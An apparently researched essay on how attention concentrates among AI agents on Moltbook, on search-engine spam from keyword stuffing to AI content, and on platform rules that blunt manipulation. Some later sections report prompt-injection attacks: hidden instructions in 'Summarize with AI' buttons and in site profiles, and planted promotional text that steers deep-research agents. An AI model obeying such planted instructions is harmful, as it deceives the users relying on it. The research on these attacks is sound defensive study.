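Almost all the studies of inequality on Moltbook cover its first days or weeks. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected 20,040 posts from the first twelve days and added up the upvotes each account received. Wang, Luo and Bai (2026), in *Toward AI Agent Behavior Research*, counted upvotes for each post. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, counted how many different agents had commented on or replied to each agent, and did not use votes. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) measured both upvotes and comments in a sample of 28,683 posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) followed the site for 60 days.

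| What the study counted | Data | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes per account | 28 January to 8 February | Gini 0.992 | Price and colleagues |
| Posts written per account | 28 January to 8 February | Gini 0.601 | Price and colleagues |
| Upvotes per post | 70,033 posts from the first days | Gini 0.982; top tenth of posts took 96.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Different agents replying to each agent | Up to 2 February | Top tenth of agents drew nearly half | Hou and Ji |
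| Upvotes per post | 28,683 posts | Gini 0.68 | *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* |
| Comments per post | 28,683 posts | Gini 0.91 | *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* |
| Posts written per agent | 60 days | Gini 0.746; top 1% wrote 31.7% | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |

The two Gini coefficients for upvotes per post, 0.982 and 0.68, are far apart because a few posts with extremely high upvote counts can dominate the measure. If 100 posts have 10 upvotes each, the Gini coefficient is 0. Adding one post with 9,000 upvotes raises it to 0.89, although the other 100 posts still have 10 each. The sample with a coefficient of 0.68 seems to contain no such outliers, since its mean was 7.1 upvotes per post and its median was 8.

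One post in Price and colleagues' data had 886,840 upvotes, or about 59 for every account they saw posting or commenting. Another sixteen posts, whose authors the site no longer named, had about two million upvotes in total. Price and colleagues left these sixteen posts out of their figures. Some of the votes may have come from accounts that never wrote anything, but the site also had no way to stop people from registering accounts in bulk with a script. When Price and colleagues removed the sixteen most upvoted accounts, the Gini coefficient for upvotes fell from 0.992 to 0.837.

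Hou and Ji's measure leaves much less room for extreme scores because it counts each agent that replies to an author only once, however often it replies. No agent in their network of 17,417 could score more than 17,416. New posts also get comments almost automatically. The median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data.

Posting is the most equal of these activities because most accounts post so little. Two thirds of the accounts that posted in the first twelve days posted only once. The coefficient of 0.601 seems to include the third of accounts that commented but never posted. Without them, it would be about 0.41.

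### Is this more unequal than among people?

Wang and colleagues compare their coefficient of 0.982 with a range of 0.20 to 0.60, which they call common in human social and economic systems. That range is too low for online attention. The investor Tunguz cites coefficients of 0.66 to 0.72 for Twitter followers and 0.91 for YouTube views. Moltbook's early upvotes were more concentrated than either, though followers and views measure different things from votes. Hou and Ji compare several features of their network with human networks, but they give no human figure for the share of replies that goes to the top tenth.

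De Marzo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying the methods of an earlier Reddit study to Moltbook. They fitted a power law to the number of comments per post, in which a larger exponent means that huge discussions are rarer. The exponent was 2.22 on Moltbook and between 1.7 and 1.9 on Reddit. If the exponent is defined in the usual way, posts with at least 1,000 comments are about one seventeenth as common as posts with at least 100 when it is 2.22, and about one sixth as common when it is 1.8. By this measure, Moltbook's largest discussions took a smaller share of all comments than Reddit's do. However, a different curve fitted the Moltbook data better, and the researchers excluded posts flooded with spam.

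Upvotes also rose more slowly with the number of comments on Moltbook than on Reddit. A post with ten times as many comments had about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with roughly ten times as many on Reddit. On both sites, most posts soon stop getting comments, but a few keep getting them for days.

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) found that a very active minority of agents dominated posting and commenting to about the same degree as on human platforms. The case that agents are much more unequal than people therefore depends on upvotes in the first days, when a handful of posts had totals that are hard to believe.

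### Early arrivals and popular posts

Price and colleagues divided accounts into four equal groups by the time of their first post. Accounts in the earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes, compared with 33, 16 and 1.9 in the later groups. The medians were much closer, at 21 for the first group and 1 for the last.

Early accounts had more days to collect votes and fewer competitors at the start. The earliest arrivals were also active for 85 hours on average, and the latest for less than one. The owners of early accounts may have been more skilled, or the site may have promoted those accounts. An early lead doesn't seem to have lasted, though. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no agents that remained influential.

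Voting can also make one post much more popular than another of equal quality, because a feed that ranks by votes shows popular posts to more agents. Suppose two equally good posts start with one vote each, and each new vote goes to a post with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. After many votes, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the posts ends up with at least 90% of the votes.

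Agents could produce the same result without any feedback. If a thousand agents see the same ten posts and all prefer the same one, it gets every vote even if the site hides the score. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation, since agents built on similar models may judge posts by similar criteria. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* provides weak evidence of shared taste, as the longest posts averaged 15.8 upvotes and the shortest 3.0. But many of the short posts were probably automated commands that no reader would have liked.

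The public data can't separate these explanations because they don't show who voted, but an experiment could. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite one on a human platform, in which researchers gave randomly chosen items a single upvote and found that this made further upvotes 32% more likely. The same test on Moltbook would show how much agents follow each other's votes.

### Templates and owners

Many early posts were written to carry out a task rather than to be read. In the ten largest topics that Price and colleagues identified, 836 of 2,659 posts were commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens, votes in a related hackathon or strings for verifying an account. One title, "Help my dream come true - uwu queen", appeared 413 times. Posts like these make the distribution of attention more unequal by adding thousands of entries that receive almost none. Over the first 60 days, 72% of posts received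 no comments.

Bulk posting also shows that attention can be scarce on a site where every reader is a machine. On 11 and 12 February, agents published up to 148,897 posts a day, while comments fell below 10,000 a day. Agents can read quickly, but an agent that visits every half hour and comments once or twice responds to only a small share of the posts.

The number of independent participants is unclear. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and De Marzo and colleagues saw only about 185,000 agents post or comment in eight months. People could also pose as agents. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, human users staged some of the most viral posts, including one in which an agent seemed to be recruiting others to invent a secret language.

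The timing of posts suggests human involvement as well. More than half appeared in six hours of the day, with a peak at 15:00 and 16:00 UTC, which is morning in New York and afternoon in Europe. Agents on a half-hourly schedule would have spread their posts more evenly. Since most accounts posted only once, the peak may reflect when people set up their agents.

A Gini coefficient calculated per account could differ substantially from one calculated per owner. If one person runs 88 agents that all upvote a friend's post, the per-account data will show 88 supporters instead of one.

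### Were the agents trying to win?

Most agents on Moltbook had little reason to compete. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no reward for taking part, only a checklist with some encouragement to be a good community member. Of the agents that posted, 91.4% never returned to their own threads. Half of the accounts in Price and colleagues' data were active for less than two and a half minutes, which is too short to learn what readers like.

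Changes to Moltbook's instructions affected agents' behaviour more than anything readers did. When the site limited how often agents could post, their behaviour changed at once. Agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until the site made it a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist after 1 March halved the number of daily posts.

The evidence on whether agents respond to upvotes is mixed. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that agents ignore feedback and that what agents write depends on their model or their original instructions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from the personality in their profile, and that the most successful agents reacted most strongly.

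Both findings can be true, since an agent can post more often without getting better at pleasing its readers. The upvotes may not have caused the increase in posting. An agent in a busy spell writes more posts, which gives it more chances of a hit, and if the spell continues it will also post more after the hit. An agent can drift from its profile without moving towards what earns upvotes. *MoltNet* also reports that agents matched their profiles less the more they interacted, so some drift would probably have happened without the upvotes.

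A minority of agents clearly did seek attention. Fourteen accounts promoted a single cryptocurrency, and entrants in a hackathon campaigned for votes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) quotes an agent that asked for upvotes to help its owner find a girlfriend. By 4 February, agents had cast about 3.4 million upvotes and only 11,197 downvotes.

Moltbook is thus a poor example of competition between optimizing agents, but it does show that attention can become very unequal when most participants aren't competing for it.

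### Simulated networks

Simulations can rule out hidden owners and fake accounts. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave language models the characteristics of American survey respondents and let them post, repost and follow each other on a very simple network. Nobody told the models to seek attention or rewarded them for getting it, but a small group still ended up with most of the followers and reposts.

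Larooij and Törnberg attribute the uneven division of attention to a feedback loop. A repost shows a user's post to new readers, some of them follow that user, and the user's next post starts with a larger audience. They tried six changes to the platform, and most helped only a little. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly, but it increased the advantage of users with extreme views.

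In a 2023 simulation by De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, agents running on GPT-3.5 chose whom to connect with, and the model was biased toward some names. This bias alone could produce an extremely centralized network. When the researchers changed the names to remove it, the results ranged from random networks to the unequal kind typical of human social media. An agent could therefore become popular on a feed because the model tends to produce its name.

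These simulations show that language models can concentrate attention on a few accounts without being asked to, which makes it less likely that people staged all of the inequality on Moltbook. They don't identify the cause, though. Feedback, shared taste and a preference for certain names all give a few accounts most of the attention, so similar curves in the simulations and on Moltbook aren't evidence of a similar process. The simulated users may also have reproduced patterns from the human posts in their training data. To separate the causes, researchers would have to run the same agents several times, hiding the vote counts in one run and shuffling the names in another.

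Neither Moltbook nor these simulations rewarded agents for engagement. El and Zou trained models on an audience's reactions but tested them in pairs, which can't show how attention is distributed across a large population. Rewards could make that distribution more or less unequal. If a few owners had much better agents, those agents would take a larger share of attention, as the best trained agent did when it won 60% of ranking contests against untrained rivals. If everyone had the same good agent, skill would stop mattering, and the winners would depend more on who posted first and who happened to get the first few votes.

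## How has the contest between search engines and optimizers gone in practice?

Most agents on Moltbook had little to gain from an upvote, but website owners have money at stake in search rankings. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites an estimate that search engine optimization (SEO), the business of raising those rankings, is worth more than $80 billion a year. Search also differs from most of the simulated contests in that the engine's operator keeps changing the ranking rule.

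### Words, links and content farms

In the 1990s, search engines such as AltaVista ranked pages largely by the words on them. Owners responded with keyword stuffing. They repeated popular search terms, sometimes in white text on a white background so that visitors wouldn't notice. Engines could blunt this by making repetition pay less. In BM25, a scoring formula from that decade, a word that appears *n* times on a page of average length earns, at a common setting,

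points = 2.2 × n / (n + 1.2)

before an adjustment for how rare the word is. Using "boots" once earns 1 point, ten times earns 1.96 and a hundred times earns 2.17. The trick works no better on language models. In the first GEO experiment, according to Martinez, keyword stuffing lowered a page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 17.7%.

Google launched in 1998 with a signal that owners couldn't simply type into their own pages. Its PageRank algorithm treated a link as a recommendation, and gave more weight to recommendations from pages that had many good links themselves:

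rank of a page = 0.15/N + 0.85 × sum over the pages linking to it of (rank of that page / number of links on it)

A page that nobody links to has a rank of 0.15/N, where N is the number of pages on the web. We can call this 1 point. Suppose the boot shop creates 100 such pages, each with a single link to the shop. The shop's page now has 1 + 0.85 × 100 = 86 points. If it links back to those 100 pages and nowhere else, the rank circulates among them and the shop's page has 310 points.

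Owners built networks like this. They also bought and traded links, and left them in comments on other people's blogs. In 2011, a *New York Times* investigation found thousands of paid links pointing to the website of the department store J. C. Penney, which ranked first in searches for many products. After Google intervened, the store fell from first to 71st in searches for one kind of luggage within two hours.

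Google couldn't handle every case by hand, so its Penguin update of 2012 automatically demoted sites with suspicious links. But this meant that anyone could hurt a competitor's ranking by buying bad links to its site. From 2016, Penguin mostly ignored such links instead of demoting the site.

Content farms such as Demand Media looked for questions that people typed into search engines, then paid freelancers about $15 an article to answer them. The articles matched the queries closely and appeared on large, established sites, so they ranked well without fake links, even when they contained almost no useful information. Google responded in 2011 with its Panda update, which judged the quality of whole sites, so many thin pages on a site could lower the rankings of its other pages. Google said that the update noticeably changed the results of nearly 12% of searches.

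The problem returned, and in August 2022 Google announced another update, this time against content "primarily created for ranking well in search engines" (Fortune, 2022). Older tricks also persisted, and Google still lists keyword stuffing and link spam among the practices it penalizes.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how well these updates worked by repeatedly collecting the results of 7,392 product-review queries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo over a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimized, to carry more affiliate links (which pay the site when a reader buys something) and to show signs of poorer writing. Most of the reviews in the search results used affiliate links, although only a small share of product reviews on the web do. Updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect on spam.

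Product reviews are among the most lucrative pages to fake, so results for other kinds of search were probably better. The study also measured the text and links on the pages, not whether readers bought the right product. It does show that sites adapted within months, while most still relied on human writers.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

A language model can do the content farm's work for almost nothing. Its text is usually fluent and original, which used to be a sign that somebody had made an effort, so it gets past some older filters that looked for copied or garbled text. *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (Montti, 2026) reports on Google research into why filters that judge the content alone may no longer be enough.

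In 2024, Google introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. The policy applies whether people or AI write the pages, and it allows useful pages written with AI.

The best recent measurement of AI text is Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Pew ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the public web between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, about 10% of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*.

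The two figures differ because most of the web is older than ChatGPT. Assuming older pages contain almost no AI text, the figures are consistent if newer pages make up about 29% of the web (0.35 × 0.29 ≈ 0.10). This is a rough check because many pages carry no date. Commercial sites account for most of the AI text. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) gives shares of about 10% for .com addresses and 1% for .edu and .gov.

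Pew Research Center notes that its snapshots probably underrepresent sites with paywalls or logins, so they may miss a lot of professional writing. Detectors also misclassify individual pages, though these errors matter less in an average over thousands of pages.

Other estimates are higher because they count different things. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025), by the SEO software company Ahrefs, found that about three quarters of 900,000 new pages contained some AI text, but only 2.5% seemed to be entirely AI-written. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the SEO agency Graphite, covered only articles and classified about half of the new ones as mostly AI-written.

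AI-written articles make up a much smaller share of search results than of new articles. In a related study, Graphite estimated that AI had written only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google's results. If half of new articles are AI-written, an AI article is about a sixth as likely to appear as a human one (14/86). The true gap is smaller, because the results also include articles that people wrote before ChatGPT.

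This gap could exist even if Google doesn't recognize AI text. Pages made in bulk tend to be on new sites with few links and little reputation, so they would rank badly even if people had written them. The 14% is also an average over articles, so it is weak evidence about whether AI text is crowding the results for a particular product.

### Google's rules and updates in 2026

Optimizers gained a second target when Google added AI Overviews, which are summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, its conversational search. Google's written policy didn't clearly cover attempts to influence these AI answers at first. As late as March 2025, it defined spam as web content "designed to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems in order to rank highly". A page can influence an AI answer without ranking highly, so the page's owner could argue that the definition didn't apply.

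On 15 May 2026, Google extended the definition to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) pointed out that the change applied existing rules to AI answers and added no new ones. On the same day, Google (2026) published a guide for site owners who want to appear in those answers. The guide recommended unique content and disputed some common advice about GEO. Puerto and colleagues had already found that most GEO techniques did little.

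Google also announced more spam updates than in recent years. The table counts the ranking updates on a public dashboard where Google records them.

| Year | Spam updates | Helpful-content and review updates | Core updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2023 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026, to 11 November | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Google began four spam updates in 2026, on 24 March, 24 June, 18 August and 24 September. The gaps between them shrank from 92 days to 55 and then 37, but Google had not announced a fifth update 48 days after the fourth.

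The count overstates how much enforcement has grown, because Google no longer lists some of its work against poor pages separately. It stopped announcing its review updates after November 2023 and merged its helpful-content system into the core ranking in March 2024. Including helpful-content and review updates, Google announced seven updates against low-quality content in 2022 and four in 2026.

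Google staff at a European event attributed the increase to far more new content and to Google's use of AI to catch more of the spam, according to an attendee's account in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026). Google reveals little else, and didn't say which kinds of spam the June update targeted (PPC Land, 2026) or publish a list of targets in August.

On 1 October, Google changed its advice on AI-written content to say that it is "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publication, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. The advice also covers page titles, the descriptions shown in search results and the text attached to images.

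An owner who followed this advice would lose much of the saving that AI offers. If a shop generates 10,000 pages and a person spends ten minutes checking each one, that takes about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work. But Google can't tell whether anybody checked the pages. At best, it can find errors that a check would have caught, and it failed to find the errors in many of its own AI answers.

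Regulation also limits what Google can do. Its site reputation policy covers pages from outside companies that rank well mainly because they sit on a respected site, such as casino advertisements on a medical site. Google may penalize such pages by hand, except in the European Economic Area, where it can only treat them as separate from the main site and let them rank on their own merits. *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* (Southern, 2026) reports that in November Google also published rules on when sites get advance notice of major ranking changes and described a new appeal route for the UK.

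Google's last core update to finish by early December ran from 10 to 24 November. *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google called it "a regular update". *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares it to Google's 2011 action against content farms, because templated sections of sites lost visibility. These descriptions are compatible, since a general change in how Google judges quality could hurt templated pages most without targeting them.

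### Ranking yourself first

A software company that wants to appear in AI answers can publish a list of the ten best products in its field and put its own at the top. The *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, by the marketing firms Minuttia and Convex Works, put 18,084 questions about software to Google Search and five AI services. Of the lists that the services cited, between 34% and 47% promoted the publisher's own product. Among those self-promoting lists, 87% ranked that product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection.

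Google seems to have acted against some of these sites in January 2026. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) cites research in which several software companies lost 29% to 49% of their search visibility within weeks. But lists remained on 55.1% of first result pages in Indig's own data. *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the median vendor's list had gained 38% in traffic since January.

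Both findings can be true, because a median can rise while a few sites lose heavily. The losses may have caused some of the gains, since a competitor's list can move up when Google removes another company's. Penalizing some companies then increases the reward for those that escape.

In October, the search consultant Lily Ray published an analysis of 100 queries about business software. When Google's AI answers cited a brand's own list that ranked the brand first, they left that brand out of the recommendation 83% of the time. Ray's earlier article, *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026), suggested that Google now separates the pages it cites from the brands it recommends. If so, a company that lists nine rivals below itself might be giving Google reasons to recommend those rivals.

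Ray has a commercial interest in the subject. She founded one search consultancy and is a vice-president at another firm. Rijo points out that consultancies like these sell help to sites that Google has demoted. The 83% figure also has no baseline. Google still recommended the brand in 17% of the answers that cited its list, but it might have done so less often without the list.

Scrunch, which works on brands' visibility in AI answers, did make a comparison and found the opposite. AI answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited the brand's own list and 19% of the time otherwise, according to *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026). However, the list may not have caused the difference, because an AI service is more likely to cite a company's page when the question suits that company's product. A fair test would be to publish lists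 for randomly chosen brands, then compare how often brands with and without lists get recommended.

### Influencing the assistant

Some companies have tried to bypass search results. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that, when clicked, sent hidden instructions to the user's AI assistant. These told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, so that it would favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The report is good evidence that ordinary businesses are attempting this, but the count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. Search engines can do little about it, since the bias would affect one person's assistant and leave the rankings unchanged.

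Other campaigns target the sources that assistants read. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of one such network, contrasts them with older search spam such as link schemes, which try to raise a page's rank so that people will visit it. A GEO campaign can publish similar claims from many accounts on many platforms and influence AI answers even if almost nobody reads the posts. Google has long used visitors' reactions to judge pages, but it can't judge a post this way if nobody visits it.

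Closing off one kind of source can also push assistants towards another. According to research that Indig cites, ChatGPT cited 30% fewer lists between December 2025 and January 2026, and the lost share went to Wikipedia and Reddit, where members of the public can write.

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech studied the risk this creates for deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, including investments, medicine and restaurants. Pages that users can edit or comment on made up 17% to 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved, and 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. The same few pages also kept turning up for different questions on a topic, so a dozen searches gave the agent less variety than one might expect.

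The researchers then simulated adding a short promotional text to one of these pages. When the open systems received the altered page, they mentioned the promoted product or business in 30% to 53% of reports. The team couldn't fully test commercial systems without planting false text online, so how well those systems resist such promotion is unknown.

None of the defences worked well. Discarding everything written by users stopped the manipulation but made the reports worse, because user-written pages often contain useful experience. Simple filters for suspicious text in the sources or the finished reports were unreliable, probably because planted recommendations look much like sincere ones. After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities reported that they had been dealing with planted posts and changed how they moderate, so volunteers now help protect AI answers.

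### Escalation, standoff or decline?

Both sides are doing more. Site owners publish far more text, and Google has widened its definition of spam, announced more spam updates and begun using AI to detect it. In an October interview, Google's John Mueller advised owners against low-effort tactics for AI search, saying Google's systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*).

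Google may remove spam sites too late to deter their owners. Suppose a site of 1,000 pages earns $50 a day until Google removes it. A content farm that pays $15 an article spends $15,000 and needs 300 days to recover its costs. If AI writes the pages for 10 cents each, the owner spends $100 and recovers it in two days. Even if a spam update removed every such site every 37 days, each site could earn up to $1,850 first, and the owner could then build another. To make the business unprofitable, Google would have to catch the pages within two days or keep them from ranking at all.

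For ordinary search results, the evidence points more to a stalemate that takes much effort to maintain than to a decline in quality. Keyword stuffing and simple link farms lost most of their value, and AI-written articles make up a far smaller share of search results than of new articles. But the updates that Bevendorff and colleagues studied worked only briefly, and self-promotional lists still thrive months after Google acted against them. AI answers are more vulnerable to manipulation, because they draw on sources that anyone can edit and tested defences either fail or reduce quality.

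Optimizers' success is also fragile. Martinez found no technique in 45 studies with a proven, lasting effect across platforms on whether AI services find a page or on what users do next. Page owners can't see which other pages a service retrieved or how it scored them.

Outside researchers have the same problem. They can't count the spam that Google blocks before anyone sees it, and they don't know what the results would have looked like without an update. They even struggle to tell whether a page was written to influence AI answers, and *GEO-Flag* (2026) reports a lack of systematic tools for this. Much of the evidence on 2026 therefore comes from consultants who track rankings for clients and tend to study the sites that lost traffic.

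AI answers also vary too much for a simple comparison before and after an update. Martinez describes a study that followed four AI services for 45 days and measured how much the cited sources overlapped when the same question was repeated. Overlap was the number of sources two answers shared as a fraction of all the sources cited in either. It was only about 0.34 to 0.42, even between answers given within 24 hours, so two answers citing ten sources each would share about five or six. A brand could therefore disappear from an answer the day after an update by chance, and a consultant who asked only once on each day would attribute the change to Google's update.

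## Which changes to the platform's rules weaken the race?

Spam updates act on pages that have already ranked. A platform can also change its rules so that exaggeration earns less in the first place, or honest work earns more. The evidence on such changes comes mostly from mathematical models and simulations, plus one set of student contests.

### Making claims checkable

Any seller can call a boot waterproof, so buyers learn nothing from the claim alone. Suppose the platform tests each boot and lets the seller decide whether to show the result. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sellers then tend to reveal everything.

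Suppose boots keep water out for between one and ten hours, with every whole number equally likely, and buyers pay $10 for each hour they expect. If nobody shows a result, buyers expect 5.5 hours and pay $55. Sellers whose boots last six hours or more earn more by showing theirs. Buyers then know that boots without a result last five hours at most, so they expect three and pay $30. Now the sellers of four-hour and five-hour boots show their results too, which lowers the price of the remaining boots to $20. This continues until only the one-hour boots have no result, and buyers can infer that any boots without a result last one hour.

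The argument requires that sellers can't forge test results, that buyers know every seller has a result, and that sellers can show it for free. If showing a result costs $8, the sellers of one-hour and two-hour boots don't show theirs and get $15. Buyers also have to treat a missing result as a sign of a bad one, and an AI agent that takes the first offer won't do that. A seller that runs its own tests can test ten pairs and show only the best result, so the platform should either run the tests or require sellers to show all their results.

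*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) applies a related idea to AI search. The platform compares each page with its previous version and gives credit, up to a cap, for facts that the old version supports and the new one makes easier to find. For example, a rewritten page about earphones earns credit for stating the battery life, but not for calling them "industry-leading". The platform subtracts this credit from a suspicion score, which is high when a large edit matches tricks the platform has seen before. The language model that writes the answer reads the pages with the lowest scores first.

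In the paper's model, penalties alone work badly when the best pages also use the most tricks, because penalizing the tricks also pushes down good content. The best posts also used the most tricks in Immorlica and colleagues' model. A small reward for checkable facts helps users if the facts are useful and no more common on manipulative pages than on others. The proof covers only small changes around a stable point.

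Xu and colleagues also simulated suppliers that rewrote their pages for five rounds under four defences. The table shows the results for shopping queries. A language model judged the quality of the rewritten pages.

| Defence | Visibility the defence removed | Visibility compared with no rewriting | Page quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model about manipulation | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.724 |
| Remove suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | 0.741 |
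| Delete typical phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | 0.726 |
| Credit checkable facts | 14.4% | +2.2% | 0.760 |

The researchers add the first two columns to get an overall score, and their method scores highest in all nine combinations of query type and answering model. But this sum can be positive only if the rewritten pages would have gained visibility without the defence. A defence that left suppliers with nothing to gain from rewriting would score zero. The figures imply that pages written under the new method would have gained about 19% with the defence off, compared with between −1% and 1% for the other three methods. The quality scores are better evidence, and they improved only slightly. The score for the final answers was 0.520, compared with 0.515 under the best alternative.

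The rule's advantage shrank but didn't disappear when suppliers knew the rule. Many fabrications went undetected when the platform accepted support from a separate page that the supplier had created, so the method accepts support only from the earlier version of the page itself. But the supplier also wrote that version, so it could put a false claim there and earn credit for displaying it more prominently in the second version.

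### Rewarding past delivery

A platform can also look at what happened after it sent a user to a supplier. In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of 100 websites, each with an agent and a short profile. A user's agent reads the profiles, chooses a few sites to query, and only then sees their documents. They replayed real search requests in order and let ten of the sites keep rewriting their profiles to win citations.

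After 60 days of requests, those ten sites had 49% more exposure than with fixed profiles, and the user's agent was choosing slightly worse sites. The profiles had almost stopped changing by then, so the race had settled at a worse outcome for users.

Guo and colleagues then added two rules. *Credit* attaches a similar past request to a site's profile as evidence, if the final answer to that request cited the site. *Withhold* drops a site that has changed its profile if the user's agent has chosen it at least twice for similar requests and no answer has ever cited it. For a request about golf tourism in Spain, the rules replaced Academia.edu with the *Guardian*. Academia.edu claimed in its rewritten profile to cover research in general, while the *Guardian* had helped answer an earlier question about Spanish golf courses.

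In the table, a quality of 100 would mean that the best choices always came first.

| Rule | Quality of chosen sites | Quality of final documents | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profiles | 51.91 | 41.32 | 5.11 |
| Rewriting, no new rule | 50.66 | 40.85 | 7.60 |
| Rewriting with Withhold | 50.87 | 41.12 | 7.14 |
| Rewriting with Credit | 52.06 | 41.20 | 6.36 |
| Rewriting with both | 52.80 | 41.56 | 7.34 |

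With both rules, the user's agent chose better sites than it had with fixed profiles, and the ten sites kept about 90% of the exposure they had gained. By the end, the share of their profile claims that no delivery supported was 44% lower than without the rules. The improvement is modest, but two further full runs and shorter runs with other language models gave similar results. The form of the record also matters, since quality fell by 2.24 points when the researchers turned the same history into an ordinary reputation score and sorted sites by it.

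The rules also remained effective against some counter-moves. Hiding instructions to the user's agent in a profile was the most profitable strategy without intervention, but was no longer profitable once the platform intervened. When sites could rewrite their documents as well as their profiles, the rules still improved quality, but the sites' exposure fell from 6.94 to 5.42.

"Delivery" here means that a language model cited the document, so a site can still benefit from writing for citations instead of readers. Withhold also doesn't apply to sites that haven't changed their profile since they registered, so a site that exaggerated from the first day would escape it. The simulation had no newcomers, who would start without a record. X's published code deals with a similar problem by boosting one little-seen post from a small account.

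### Making small differences matter less

How hard suppliers compete also depends on how the platform turns scores into exposure. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the best page gets everything. Under proportional ranking, each page gets a share:

share of page *i* = g(dᵢ) / [g(d₁) + … + g(dₙ)]

Here dᵢ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the page's distance from what the searcher wants, and g is a score that falls as that distance grows.

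Suppose g(d) = 1.1 − d, and the boot shop's page has a distance of 0.2 while the rival's has 0.3. The shop gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53% of the exposure. If the rival improves its page to 0.19, its share rises from 47% to just over 50%. Under winner-takes-all, the same edit would raise its share from 0% to 100%. Proportional ranking works like a low *r* in Tullock's contest, where attention responds less sharply to effort, so sellers spend less.

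*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) proves a condition under which this kind of competition settles. In its model, publishers want exposure but lose something by moving away from their original page. Each can use any learning method that does about as well in the long run as the best single page would have done. If g is concave, meaning that it falls at a constant or increasing rate as distance grows, the average of each publisher's pages approaches a Nash equilibrium. The straight line in the boot example meets this condition.

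Competition under a winner-takes-all rule can also settle in some models. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that ranking by probable relevance always leads to an equilibrium when authors make only changes that benefit them, while some other rules may not. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) get a different result for AI search in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*. One reason may be that publishers in their model compete to be close to an answer that changes whenever they change their pages. The table covers answers that draw on every publisher's page. The softmax rule is a form of proportional ranking whose g isn't concave, and the linear rule makes exposure fall in a straight line with distance.

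| Rule for giving out citations | In theory | In simulations with five publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | May have no equilibrium | Almost never settled |
| Softmax | May never settle | Always settled |
| Linear | Always settles | Always settled |

Most real systems write an answer from a few retrieved pages, and then even the linear rule loses its guarantee.

The more stable rules generally gave users less relevant answers and citations than winner-takes-all did, although publishers had to change their pages much more under winner-takes-all. When the answer came entirely from publishers' pages, however, winner-takes-all made it less relevant. The model may overstate the race's benefits, because it lets a page gain exposure only by moving closer to the answer, not by just appearing to.

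Proportional ranking also shows many readers the second-best page, and it rewards a supplier for publishing two pages. If the boot shop publishes a second page as good as its first, its combined share rises from 53% to 69%. If the rival does the same, the shares return to where they were and both shops have paid for an extra page. X discourages repeat entries by cutting the score of an author's second post, though a shop could open a second account.

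### Refusing to list the same page ten times

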